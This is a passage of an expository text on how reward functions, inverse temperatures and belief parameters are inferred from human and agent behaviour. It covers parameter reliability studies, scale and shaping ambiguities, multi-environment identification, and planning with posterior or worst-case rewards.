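*Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* (Lebreton, Bacily and colleagues, 2019) shows how unstable estimates of the inverse temperature can be. In each of two experiments, 18 people chose between pairs of symbols that won or lost them up to €1. The best-fitting model had separate learning rates for the chosen symbol, the unchosen symbol and the "context" (the pair's average value). Lebreton and colleagues estimated each person's parameters by maximum likelihood and again with a prior. The table gives the averages, with standard errors for the inverse temperature.

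| Parameter | Experiment 1, maximum likelihood | Experiment 1, with prior | Experiment 2, maximum likelihood | Experiment 2, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | 54.0 ± 38.8 | 12.7 ± 1.5 | 83.1 ± 73.2 | 6.9 ± 0.8 |
| Learning rate, chosen | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Learning rate, unchosen | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Learning rate, context | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

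The prior hardly changes the learning rates but cuts the average inverse temperature by three quarters in the first experiment and by more than nine tenths in the second. A single person could account for most of the drop. If 17 people had an inverse temperature of 15 and the 18th had 714, the mean and standard error would match the first experiment's. Someone who almost always picks the symbol with the higher modelled value can produce an estimate that high, for the same reason that the perfectly consistent traveller had no maximum-likelihood estimate.

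The prior was a gamma distribution with a mean of 6. Raising $\beta$ from 15 to 714 lowers the log prior density by 139, which far outweighs any small gain in fit. The prior therefore produces a sensible estimate, but one that depends heavily on how fast the prior's tail falls. Both sets of estimates are single points. A posterior for this person would have shown a firm lower limit on $\beta$ and a long upper tail whose length depends on the prior.

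The paper's main finding does not depend on this number. People were more confident when learning to win money than when learning to avoid losing it, although they did equally well at both. Lebreton and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned value of the context, which depends on the payouts and the learning rates. The prior barely affected the learning rates.

### Correlating parameters with other measures

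Researchers often compare fitted parameters with brain activity, symptoms or performance on another task. To fit a model with an unknown scale, they fix one parameter at the same value for everyone. Van Maanen and Miletić show that the choice of which parameter to fix can change which correlations appear.

Van Maanen and Miletić's simplest example is signal detection, in which a person says whether a faint signal is present. The model has a signal strength, a noise level, and a criterion for how strong an impression must be before the person says yes. Multiplying all three by the same number leaves the answers unchanged. They simulated 20 people whose criterion rose with some outside factor. When they fixed the noise at 1, as is usual, the estimated criterion correlated strongly with the factor. When they fixed the signal strength instead, the factor correlated most strongly with the noise.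 When they fixed the criterion, the factor had only a weak negative correlation with signal strength.

They then reanalysed one of their own experiments, which had compared people's decisions with how precisely they could reproduce a time interval. In the decision model, evidence for each answer builds up until one reaches a threshold. People with precise timing had higher thresholds when the noise was fixed. When the threshold was fixed instead, the same people appeared to accumulate evidence for the wrong answer more slowly, which researchers could have reported as evidence that good timers suppress irrelevant information.

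The two versions fit the data equally well. They do not contradict each other, because the first is about the ratio of threshold to noise and the second is about the ratio of speed to threshold. Van Maanen and Miletić recommend giving every parameter its units so readers can see which ratio a correlation concerns. In reward learning, a correlation between anxiety and inverse temperature with $\rho$ fixed at 1 is equally a correlation between anxiety and reward sensitivity with $\beta$ fixed at 1.

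They also suggest fixing only the group's average and letting individuals vary around it. This is more realistic, but each person's choices still determine only the product of the two parameters, so the split of individual differences between them depends on the prior.

### Recovery and retest

A parameter can describe a person only if it can be measured and stays fairly stable over time. Researchers check measurability by trying to recover parameters from simulated choices, and stability by giving people the same task twice. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) did both for two common tasks, with five weeks between sessions. In the bandit task, 69 people chose between pictures with fixed chances of winning or losing. In the reversal task, 47 people chose between two shapes, and the better one changed from time to time.

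They fitted each model by maximum likelihood, by MAP with priors based on the group, and by a hierarchical Bayesian method that estimates the group's distribution together with each person's parameters. The table gives correlations for their simpler model, listing recovery first and retest second.

| Task and fit | Inverse temperature | Learning rate, gains | Learning rate, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
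| Bandit, maximum likelihood | 0.61 / 0.07 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.79 / 0.16 |
| Bandit, MAP | 0.83 / 0.38 | 0.61 / 0.24 | 0.87 / 0.20 |
| Bandit, hierarchical | 0.84 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.22 | 0.87 / 0.21 |
| Reversal, maximum likelihood | 0.75 / 0.01 | 0.65 / 0.11 | 0.76 / 0.40 |
| Reversal, MAP | 0.90 / 0.53 | 0.74 / −0.15 | 0.86 / 0.40 |
| Reversal, hierarchical | 0.88 / 0.61 | 0.74 / 0.01 | 0.82 / 0.56 |

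Priors improved estimates of the inverse temperature most, as one would expect if maximum likelihood estimates sometimes approach the upper limit, which was 20 here. MAP and hierarchical fits gave similar results, so most of the improvement came from information about the group. Neither method made estimates of the learning rate for gains reliable.

Estimation error explains only part of the low retest correlations. When Schaaf and colleagues simulated people whose parameters stayed the same, the hierarchical fit gave a retest correlation of 0.81 for the inverse temperature in the bandit task, compared with 0.41 in real people. The real participants may have changed over the five weeks or used strategies that the model leaves out. Mood had some effect, since people learned faster from losses in the bandit task when stressed and more slowly when happy.

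Simple measures of behaviour were more stable than most of the parameters. How often a person repeated a choice after a win had a retest correlation of 0.53 in the bandit task and 0.63 in the reversal task. A trade-off between parameters could produce this pattern, because two similar sets of choices can have best-fitting parameter values that are far apart on a ridge of nearly equal fit.

Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, ran a larger study with 548 people and five tasks, which 115 of them repeated after two weeks. They used hierarchical Bayesian models. The average retest reliability was 0.426 when they correlated point estimates from the two sessions, and 0.635 when they fitted both sessions in one model and estimated the correlation inside it.

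The joint model uses each person's whole posterior, so a vague estimate has less influence than a precise one. With point estimates, the inverse temperature in a task with four doors that worked like slot machines had a correlation of −0.227 with a similar parameter in an exploration task. In the joint model, the correlation was 0.345, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.258 to 0.432. The increase in size is about what one would expect if each point estimate had a reliability of 0.66, and the sign changed only because Pike and colleagues had inverted one of the parameters. They applied the joint model only to the pair of inverse temperatures with the strongest correlation, and describe the result as an upper bound. Learning rates in different tasks were generally unrelated.

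Full posteriors can also weaken an apparent finding. In a task that measures bias towards the more rewarding option, people with less motivation and interest seemed to have slightly lower reward sensitivity (correlation −0.10, p = 0.023). Estimating the effect inside the model gave 0.016 with a standard deviation of 0.427, so the data provide almost no information about it. Reward sensitivity also had the worst parameter recovery in the study, at 0.459. Three of the four parameters in the task had a retest reliability of zero whichever method Pike and colleagues used.

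### How a prior can raise apparent reliability

Katahira, Oba and Toyama (2024), in *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?*, show that a prior can raise a study's retest correlation by giving less weight to the people whose parameters are hardest to measure. A higher correlation therefore does not always mean that the study has measured each person better.

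Suppose the true parameter has a standard deviation of 1 across people and does not change between sessions. Half the people have estimates with a standard error (SE) of 0.5. The other half, who may have paid less attention, have estimates with an SE of 2. The retest correlation within a group is $1/(1+\text{SE}^2)$, which is 0.8 for the first half and 0.2 for the second. Across everyone, the average error variance is 2.125, so the retest correlation without a prior is $1/3.125 = 0.32$.

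Now add a normal prior that matches the population. It pulls each estimate towards the mean, multiplying the distance from the mean by 0.8 for attentive people and by 0.2 for inattentive ones. In each group, the variance of the new estimates equals this factor, and their covariance between sessions equals its square. The overall correlation is therefore

$$\frac{0.8^2 + 0.2^2}{0.8 + 0.2} = 0.68.$$

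The overall correlation has more than doubled, but the correlation within each half is unchanged. The inattentive people's estimates are now so close to the mean that they hardly affect the overall correlation. In one simulated sample of this kind, Katahira and colleagues found an increase from 0.413 to 0.657. If everyone's estimates were equally precise, the prior would multiply all distances from the mean by the same factor, and the correlation would not change.

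Reward learning often has this mixture, because random choices provide little information about a learning rate. People with a low inverse temperature choose more randomly, so estimates of their learning rates are imprecise. Katahira and colleagues note that patients with psychiatric disorders often have lower inverse temperatures. A reliability of 0.68 for a whole sample could be seriously misleading about the patients in it, but it is still useful for judging how much estimation error weakens a correlation across the sample.

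The joint model needs a separate caution. Katahira and colleagues split the retest correlation of point estimates into two factors:

$$\text{retest} = \text{corr}(\text{true}_1, \text{true}_2) \times \text{corr}(\text{true}, \text{estimate})^2.$$

The first factor measures how stable people are, and the second how precisely one session measures them, assuming both sessions are equally precise. They argue that the correlation inside a joint model may mainly reflect the first factor. Results from Schaaf and colleagues support this. For simulated people who did not change, joint modelling gave retest correlations above 0.98, even though it recovered their true parameters slightly less well than separate fits did.

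On this reading, Pike and colleagues' figures give a second factor of about $0.426/0.635 = 0.67$. The division is rough because the averages cover many parameters, but it suggests that estimation error and real change over two weeks reduced reliability by similar amounts. Both matter to a clinician judging one patient from one session, so the lower figure, 0.426, is the relevant one.

### Perception: the weight on what a person sees

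Models of perception and movement have the same kind of problem, but involve beliefs as well as rewards. Suppose someone throws a bean bag at a target. She sees the distance imprecisely, combines what she sees with an expectation of where targets usually are, and tries to keep the loss from missing low. In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) infer her expectations, her loss function and the noise in her senses and movements from a record of targets and throws.

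For most cost functions, no simple formula gives the best throw. Straub and colleagues train a neural network to find it for any combination of parameters. Training takes ten minutes, after which they can draw 20,000 posterior samples for a typical dataset in ten seconds.

Their model works with the logarithm of distance because errors in perception and movement tend to grow with size. Let $x$ be the log of the target's distance and $\log m$ what the thrower perceives, with sensory uncertainty $\sigma$. Before looking, she expects $x$ to be near $\log \mu_0$, with prior uncertainty $\sigma_0$. If both distributions are normal, her most probable value of $x$ minimises

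$$\frac{(x - \log m)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{(x - \log \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = w \log m + (1-w)\log\mu_0$, where

$$w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The weight $w$ on the observation depends only on the ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma$, so a person with sharp eyesight and firm expectations can weight what she sees just as heavily as someone with poor eyesight and vague expectations.

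The sizes of the two uncertainties do affect the throws in other ways, but the remaining parameters can make up for this. Suppose the cost is the squared distance from the target, and the thrower's movements add noise $\sigma_r$ to the log distance. Her log throws are then normally distributed around a straight line in the log of the target distance. The slope of the line is $w$, the intercept is

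$$(1-w)\log\mu_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w\sigma^2 - 3\sigma_r^2),$$

and the variance around it is $w^2\sigma^2 + \sigma_r^2$. The data therefore supply three numbers, but the model has four unknowns. The table gives two throwers who would produce exactly the same distribution of throws. The first has the parameters that Straub and colleagues used in a simulation.

| Quantity | First thrower | Second thrower |
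|---|---|---|
| Sensory uncertainty, $\sigma$ | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Prior uncertainty, $\sigma_0$ | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Movement noise, $\sigma_r$ | 0.10 | 0.059 |
| Prior mean, $\mu_0$ | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| Weight on the observation, $w$ | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Standard deviation of log throws | 0.123 | 0.123 |

Any sensory uncertainty up to 0.34 would fit the throws equally well, and at 0.34 the movement noise would be zero. More throws of the same kind would not narrow this range. Straub and colleagues found the ridge in their posterior samples and dealt with it by fixing $\sigma$ at its true value. In a real experiment, this would mean measuring the person's sensory uncertainty in a separate test.

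### Expectations or costs?

Suppose the thrower's bean bags usually land short. She may expect targets to be closer than they are, or she may mind overshooting more than undershooting. In one simulation by Straub and colleagues, the cost function penalised an overshoot about 2.4 times as heavily as an undershoot of the same size. The posterior contained the true values but had a strong correlation between the prior mean and the cost asymmetry. Over 100 simulated datasets, fixing either one at its true value improved the estimate of the other.

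Effort causes a similar problem, and it has a simple formula. Suppose the thrower minimises

$$b\,(s-r)^2 + (1-b)\,r^2,$$

where $s$ is the distance of the target, $r$ the length of the throw and $b$ the weight on accuracy. The best throw is then $b$ times what it would be without any cost of effort. On the log scale, $b$ and $\mu_0$ affect the throws only through the sum

$$\log b + (1-w)\log \mu_0.$$

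At a single level of sensory uncertainty, $w$ is constant and the data determine only this sum. When $w = 0.5$, a thrower with $b = 0.9$ who expects targets at 1.5 metres has the same sum as one with $b = 0.8$ who expects them at 1.9 metres.

The remedy that Straub and colleagues propose is to change how clearly people can see the target, for example by lowering its contrast. This changes how much they rely on their expectations but should leave their costs alone. In their simulation, the sensory uncertainty was either 0.1 or 0.2, and the prior uncertainty was 0.2, so $w$ was 0.8 or 0.5. The two conditions then give two equations:

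$$\log b + 0.2\log\mu_0 = c_1, \qquad \log b + 0.5\log\mu_0 = c_2.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $\mu_0$, much as the traveller's second price separated $\beta w_t$ from $\beta w_c$. The two throwers who behaved identically at the higher uncertainty throw distances that differ by 7 per cent at the lower one.

Straub and colleagues compared 45 trials at each of two uncertainty levels with 90 trials at a single level. Testing at both levels gave precise estimates of the prior mean and the effort cost. With 90 trials at either level alone, the posteriors were wider and the two parameters more strongly correlated. Extra trials at one level cannot help because, under the formula with known noise, the likelihood at the higher uncertainty is exactly flat from a prior mean of 1.2 metres to one of 4.9 metres, where the permitted range of $b$ ends. With 45 trials at each level, the standard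 error would be about 12 per cent for the prior mean and 5 per cent for $b$.

This simulation concerned the cost of effort, so it does not show how well the design would work for an asymmetric cost. Someone who fears overshooting leaves a bigger margin when she sees less clearly, so the effect of the cost changes between conditions too. The two effects change by different amounts, so the design should still separate them, though perhaps less precisely. The design also assumes that people keep the same expectations and costs when the target becomes harder to see.

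In data from real people, the assumed cost function can change the inferred prior. Straub and colleagues fitted seven cost functions to data from one person in each of three experiments. For the person throwing bean bags, every cost gave a prior mean close to the true average target distance of 2.15 metres. For the person sliding a virtual puck, the prior means were very uncertain and the data could not distinguish the costs. For the person reproducing forces by hand, different costs led to very different prior means. A posterior computed under only one cost would leave out that disagreement.

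### Inferring beliefs and costs from continuous movement

Unlike the bean-bag thrower, who acts once per trial, someone steering towards a goal keeps adjusting, and each movement can change what she sees next. Inverse optimal control infers the costs that would make her path the best one, such as the weights on distance from the goal and on effort. As with rewards, it recovers only the ratios of these weights unless one of them is known.

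Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) adapted the method to human movement, where noise grows with the force a person uses. In 2023, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues extended it to nonlinear tasks in which the researcher does not observe the motor commands. In simulations, they could separate perceptual uncertainty from costs, partly because a person who sees poorly may take a detour to see better, which a dislike of effort would not explain.

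Inverse rational control also allows for false beliefs. It assumes that an animal or person chooses the best actions for the world as they believe it to be. The method then infers those beliefs and their rewards together. Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020) developed a version for continuous movement and recovered both from simulated agents. The method needs a sequence of actions, because a single choice may reveal only the product of a reward and its believed probability. For example, an animal that looks under a stone may think it has a 50 per cent chance of finding food worth 10 units, or a 10 per cent chance of finding food worth 50. How long it keeps searching after finding nothing under several stones can help to separate the two, provided the researcher has the right model of how its beliefs change.

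## Setting the scale, gathering better data and acting on what remains

When choices don't determine the scale of a reward, an observer can choose a unit, gather a different kind of data, or make a decision that allows for the uncertainty. Choosing a unit is easiest, and it is enough for describing one person in one setting.

### Reporting a ratio or choosing a unit

Transport economists usually report the value of time, which is the weight on a minute divided by the weight on a pound. For the traveller with two routes, this ratio is 20 pence a minute whatever her inverse temperature. A planner can use it directly. If a bypass saves 1,000 such travellers six minutes a day each, the saving is worth £1,200 a day.

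The ratio still depends on the rest of the model. Tran and colleagues point out that an analyst doesn't observe which routes a traveller considered. If a driver has never heard of a fast toll road, a model that includes it among her options will treat her failure to use it as reluctance to pay.

A fitting program needs a number for every parameter, so the analyst fixes one parameter. The predicted choices are the same whichever one is fixed. Setting the traveller's $w_c$ to 1 measures reward in pounds and gives $w_t = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.995$. Setting $w_t$ to 1 measures reward in minutes and gives $w_c = 5$ and $\beta = 0.199$. Setting $\beta$ to 1 measures reward relative to the noise in her choices and gives $w_t = 0.199$ and $w_c = 0.995$.

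The precision of an estimate depends on the unit, however. In pounds, the weight on time has a standard error of 10 per cent, because it is the ratio of the two weights. In units of noise, its standard error is 25 per cent, because it also includes the uncertainty about how consistently she chooses. Readers therefore need to know the unit to interpret an interval.

Fixing a weight at 1 also assumes that it is positive and not close to zero. The Fortaleza drivers' weight on distance was almost zero, so measuring their reward in kilometres would have made the weight on time very large and unstable. Fixing $\beta$ avoids this problem, but makes it harder to compare people who choose with different amounts of noise.

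### Fixing the reward of a reference action

In a sequence of choices, the observer also has to deal with potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. The usual convention sets the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues list some alternatives, such as making the rewards in each state add up to zero. If another dataset records the rewards that a known policy earned, the observer can replace the convention with a measurement, the average of those rewards in each state.

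There is sometimes an economic reason to choose a particular reference action. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time. Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who stops gets nothing more from the series, so they gave stopping a reward of zero. They used the fitted rewards to predict the effect of new pricing rules, and found that making weak episodes free could increase later purchases by readers who were willing to pay.

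Stopping probably isn't worth exactly zero, since the reader can do something else with the evening. If its value is the same after every episode, assuming zero does little harm, because it only subtracts a constant from each episode's inferred reward. The error matters when the true value of the reference action varies from state to state.

Suppose the commuter's river road leads to a bridge and her warehouse road to a roundabout. The rewards on the two roads and afterwards are the same, except that the view from the bridge adds 2 to the reward of every action there. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the log odds that she takes the river road are $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, so she takes it 86 per cent of the time.

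The observer chooses "drive straight on" as the reference action at the bridge and the roundabout, and sets its reward to zero. Its true reward at the bridge is 2, so every inferred reward there is 2 too low. The fitting program has to add 1.8 to the reward of the river road itself to match the driver's choices at the first junction. The model then correctly predicts 86 per cent.

The council closes the bridge and diverts the river road to the roundabout. The view is gone, so the commuter has no reason to prefer either road and takes each half the time. The model still gives the river road an extra 1.8 and predicts that the commuter will take it 86 per cent of the time. The observer could not have foreseen this error from the original log, because both explanations fitted it perfectly. For this reason, Rawat and Rust call the assumption of a known reference reward "far from innocuous".

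Van der Laan and colleagues prove that every reward in the shaping family leads to the same prediction when an option is removed from the menu, as long as the remaining actions lead where they did before. If the commuter also had a motorway and the council closed the warehouse road, the observer could predict how she would divide her trips between the other two routes, even with the wrong reference reward. Predictions can be wrong when a change affects where an action leads or how heavily the agent discounts.

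Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 simulation by Fu and colleagues in which a four-legged robot "ant" learned to walk from demonstrations and then had two of its legs disabled. An imitation method whose learned reward depended on the original dynamics failed completely. Another method, which tried to separate the reward from a shaping term, let the ant learn to crawl instead. The second method's guarantee holds only if transitions are predictable and the reward depends only on the state, and neither condition is common in economic data.

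A reference action doesn't determine the scale either. If its reward is zero, doubling all the rewards leaves it unchanged. If its reward is known to be, say, 3, the log odds of choosing another action with reward $r$ over it in a single choice are $\beta(r-3)$, which leaves both $\beta$ and $r$ unknown. The observer needs two actions whose rewards are known and different.

### Watching the same agent in two environments

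The observer can collect data that show where the reward belongs instead of assuming it. The bridge closure would have provided such data. Before the closure, the log odds of 1.8 were the sum of any difference between the roads and 0.9 times the difference in what followed. After it, both roads led to the same place, so the log odds of zero meant that the roads themselves were equally good. Subtracting the second log odds from the first leaves 1.8, which is 0.9 times the value of the view, so that value is 2.

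Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two agents have the same reward and a known, equal inverse temperature, but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of an unknown value function, $v$ for one and $\tilde v$ for the other. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') - v(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde v(s') + \tilde v(s).$$

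The observer knows the left-hand side, so this is a system of linear equations in the two value functions. With 20 junctions and three roads out of each, there are 60 equations and 40 unknowns. Adding suitable constants to both value functions doesn't change the equations. If at least one of the value functions has no other ambiguity, Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments "value-distinguishing". The reward is then identified up to a constant.

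The equations may also have no solution. Then no single reward explains both agents, so some assumption is wrong. This check is useful because a shared reward is a strong assumption, especially when the two discount factors belong to different people.

Two different discount factors can work like the bridge closure. Suppose a second commuter has the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5. With the bridge open, her log odds for the river road are $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, so she takes it 73 per cent of the time. The two commuters' log odds differ by 0.8 and their discount factors differ by 0.4, and dividing the first difference by the second gives 2 again.

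The environments have to differ enough for the answer to be useful. If each of the log odds has a standard error of 0.1, comparing discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 gives the value of the view with a standard error of 0.35, while comparing 0.90 with 0.89 gives one of 14. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how strongly the linear system magnifies errors. A pair of environments can pass their test exactly and still leave the reward very weakly identified.

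An observer who cannot run experiments may have data from only one environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been very high and had varied little. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues estimated a model of car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used it to predict the effects of other taxes. They found that a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax could benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Because the car tax had varied so little, these predictions rely on the model's assumptions for much of what data from a second environment would otherwise provide.

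### More environments do not fix the scale

The second environment identifies the reward up to a constant because Cao and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the noise level, which sets the scale. If the noise level is unknown but the same in both environments, the observer can multiply the reward, both value functions and $1/\beta$ by the same number, and every equation above still holds. Adding more environments of this kind would not determine the scale.

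Cao and colleagues contrast their theorem with results by Amin and Singh in 2016 and by Amin and co-authors in 2017. In those papers, the observer watches an agent in several well-chosen environments and recovers a state-only reward up to an additive constant and a scale factor. The extra ambiguity in scale arises because the earlier model has no noise level to serve as a unit, so it doesn't necessarily make the results weaker.

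To separate the size of a reward from the noise, the observer needs a reward difference of known size. A toll provides one if rewards are measured in pounds. The observer can also estimate $\beta$ from choices between known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues did in their grid worlds, and then use that value when inferring an unknown reward. This works only if the person is equally consistent in both tasks, which they may not be if one is harder or more tiring.

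| Response | Removes potential shaping? | Separates reward size from noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one weight or $\beta$ by convention | No | No, it only sets the unit |
| Set the reward of a reference action | Yes, correctly if the assumed reward is true | No |
| Observe two sufficiently different environments or discount factors | Yes, up to a constant | No |
| Observe agents in several groups | Yes, up to a constant | No |
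| Include a toll or payment of known worth | Not by itself | Yes |
| Measure $\beta$ with known rewards | No | Yes, if $\beta$ stays the same |

### Changing an agent's partners

Other people can also provide the second environment. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents who care about each other's rewards as well as their own. Within a group, agent $i$ acts on

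$$R_i = r_i + \lambda_i\,\bar r_{-i},$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own "intrinsic" reward, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average intrinsic reward of the other members, and $\lambda_i$ is the agent's altruism. An altruism of 0 means the agent is selfish, 1 means it values the others' average reward as much as its own, and a negative number means it wants the others to do badly.

Someone watching a single group may be unable to tell kindness from self-interest. A cook who passes the onions may want the other cook to succeed or may only want the soup finished. A different partner responds differently, so the same action leads to different results. For the cook, changing partners therefore works like changing the transition probabilities.

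Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, if each agent appears in two groups that differ enough, the observer can recover every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. This requires only one more agent than the group size. For example, if three cooks work in pairs, an observer who watches all three pairs sees each cook with two partners. They assume that the agents have reached an equilibrium with softmax choices and that the observer knows the agents' common inverse temperature.

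In one experiment, Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated three chefs in a small kitchen, each with a different reward for cooking or delivering soup. All the chefs were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism between −0.25 and 0. The observer received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three pairs. The method first inferred a posterior over the chefs' policies, then gave more weight to rewards under which those policies were close to softmax responses. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in inferred altruism was 0.076 with one pair and 0.008 with three. The error in intrinsic rewards fell from 0.225 to 0.016.

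They then used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner with any level of altruism. When the rewards came from all three pairs, the partner helped a chef almost as much as a partner that knew the true rewards. An older method that learned from one pair confused the chefs' rewards with their hostility. Making its partner more "altruistic" did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse.

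In random games with three players, the benefit of several groups depended on the method. For the method used with the chefs, the altruism error fell from 0.352 with one group to 0.024 with several. For a second method, which used the softmax equilibrium as its likelihood, it fell only from 0.059 to 0.040. The second method's low error with one group is surprising, because one group leaves shaping ambiguity in theory. The experiments may have ruled out many of the alternatives by confining intrinsic rewards to the range from 0 to 1 and using true rewards that were all 0 or 1. These limits also provide most of the information about the scale, since the observer had only a prior for the inverse temperature.

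The assumption of equal consistency also affects the altruism estimates. In a pair, one chef's choices depend on $\beta_1(r_1 + \lambda_1 r_2)$, and a selfish partner's choices depend on $\beta_2 r_2$. An observer who assumes the inverse temperatures $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal will estimate $\lambda_1\beta_1/\beta_2$ instead of $\lambda_1$. If the first chef is twice as consistent as the second, an altruism of −0.1 will look like −0.2. A third chef could expose the mistake, because the first chef's apparent altruism would then differ between partners, which the model does not allow.

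### Planning with the posterior mean

Sometimes the observer has to act before better data arrive. Suppose a planner must choose one policy while still uncertain about the reward weights $w$. If the reward is linear in known features, the return of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi;w) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w^\top\phi(s_t,a_t)\right] = w^\top\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

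The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the expected discounted total of each feature. With known dynamics and a fixed policy, it doesn't depend on $w$. Averaging the return over the posterior therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\pi;w) \mid \mathcal{D}] = \mathbb{E}[w \mid \mathcal{D}]^\top \mu(\pi).$$

The policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has the highest expected return, so two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same policy, even if one is tightly concentrated and the other is spread along a long ridge.

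Besides linearity, the result requires that the planner know the dynamics, care only about the average return, and learn nothing more about the reward while acting. A planner who wants to avoid disasters, or who can ask questions along the way, needs the rest of the posterior.

The planner's choice can also depend on the scale of the weights being averaged. Suppose two sets of weights, $(1,2)$ and $(10,5)$, are equally likely, and the planner must choose between a route with one unit of scenery, the first feature, and a route with one unit of quiet, the second. The first set favours quiet and the second favours scenery. Their average is $(5.5, 3.5)$, so the planner chooses scenery, but only because the numbers in the second set are larger. If the weights in each set are rescaled to add up to 1, the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the planner has no preference.

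Conventions that are interchangeable for a single reward can even lead to opposite decisions when the planner averages several:

| Convention | First weights | Second weights | Average | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | (1, 2) | (10, 5) | (5.5, 3.5) | Scenery |
| Weights add up to 1 | (0.33, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.5, 0.5) | Neither |
| Weight on scenery is 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1.25) | Quiet |
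| Weight on quiet is 1 | (0.5, 1) | (2, 1) | (1.25, 1) | Scenery |

If the difference in size is real, the planner should use it, because a mistake matters more to someone with weights of 10 and 5 than to someone with weights of 1 and 2. But if the data identify only the ratios, the sizes, and therefore the decision, come from the prior or the convention. The planner can check for this by multiplying one set of weights by a constant and seeing whether the recommended route changes. Here, multiplying the weights of 1 and 2 by 10 gives an average of $(10, 12.5)$, and the planner switches to quiet.

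### The case for the most probable reward

Choi and Kim preferred the MAP estimate in 2011 because the posterior mean includes rewards that are inconsistent with the expert's behaviour, so the best policy for the mean can differ from the expert's, as it did in their row of five states. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for $w$ if $w^\top\mu(\pi) \ge w^\top\mu(\pi')$ for every other policy $\pi'$. If two sets of weights satisfy all these inequalities, their average does too. So if the expert's policy is optimal for every reward in the posterior, it is also optimal for the mean. It can fail to be optimal for the mean only when the posterior gives some probability to rewards for which it is not optimal, as happens with a softmax likelihood.

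An observer who is sure that the expert never errs can exclude rewards under which the expert's behaviour would be suboptimal, and then safely use the posterior mean. If the expert might err, departing from the expert's behaviour could be an improvement. The MAP estimate is sensible for imitating the expert, but it isn't generally the best choice for achieving a high expected return.

Suppose one reward has a posterior probability of 40 per cent and makes a shortcut worth 1. Two others have 30 per cent each and make it worth −10, perhaps because each penalises a different danger. The usual road is worth 0 under all three. A planner that uses only the most probable reward takes the shortcut, although its expected value under the full posterior is −5.6.

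The scale of the MAP estimate can be arbitrary too. As the traveller's example showed, a different prior moves the estimate along the ridge. This does not affect the best policy for a single reward, but it does affect any decision that depends on the reward's size.

### Choosing for the worst case

A planner can also avoid choosing a single reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the set of all rewards that fit the evidence, without assigning probabilities to them. They also define a loss for the task in hand, such as how much return a policy gives up in a new environment. They then choose the action whose largest possible loss over that set is smallest:

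$$x^\star \in \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r,x).$$

The smallest achievable worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data are for that task. The same driving data can be adequate for imitating a driver but useless for predicting how the driver would respond to a new road.

Their example is a road with three lanes and three kinds of object: balls, squares and triangles. The task is to estimate how much a person called Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. Her true rewards for the objects are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, so the true difference in return is 0.39. The algorithm isn't given these numbers. It receives six pieces of evidence, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, and finds that the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02.

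The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The range also includes zero, so the evidence doesn't show which policy Alice prefers, and an estimate of 0.20 alone wouldn't show that uncertainty.

Lazzati and Metelli also show that, when the task is to report a reward, the safest choice is the centre of the set of rewards that fit the evidence. That centre can lie outside the set if the set has an irregular shape. This weakens Choi and Kim's objection to the mean, because a reward that could not have produced the behaviour may still be the best compromise among rewards that could.

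The robust approach still does not solve the scale problem. In the scenery and quiet example, choosing scenery loses 1 unit if the first weights are true, and choosing quiet loses 5 if the second are true. The robust planner chooses scenery, so the weights with the larger numbers again determine the choice. In Alice's example, rewards must lie between 0 and 1. If the evidence were only preferences and perfectly optimal demonstrations, allowing rewards up to 2 would double both ends of the range and the worst-case error.

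Minimax planning can also be too cautious, because it gives implausible rewards as much influence as plausible ones. A posterior allows a compromise, such as planning for the worst tenth of rewards, as Bajgar and colleagues did in their grid worlds. This compromise requires the posterior to be accurate at the extremes, where approximations are often poor.

### Asking a better question

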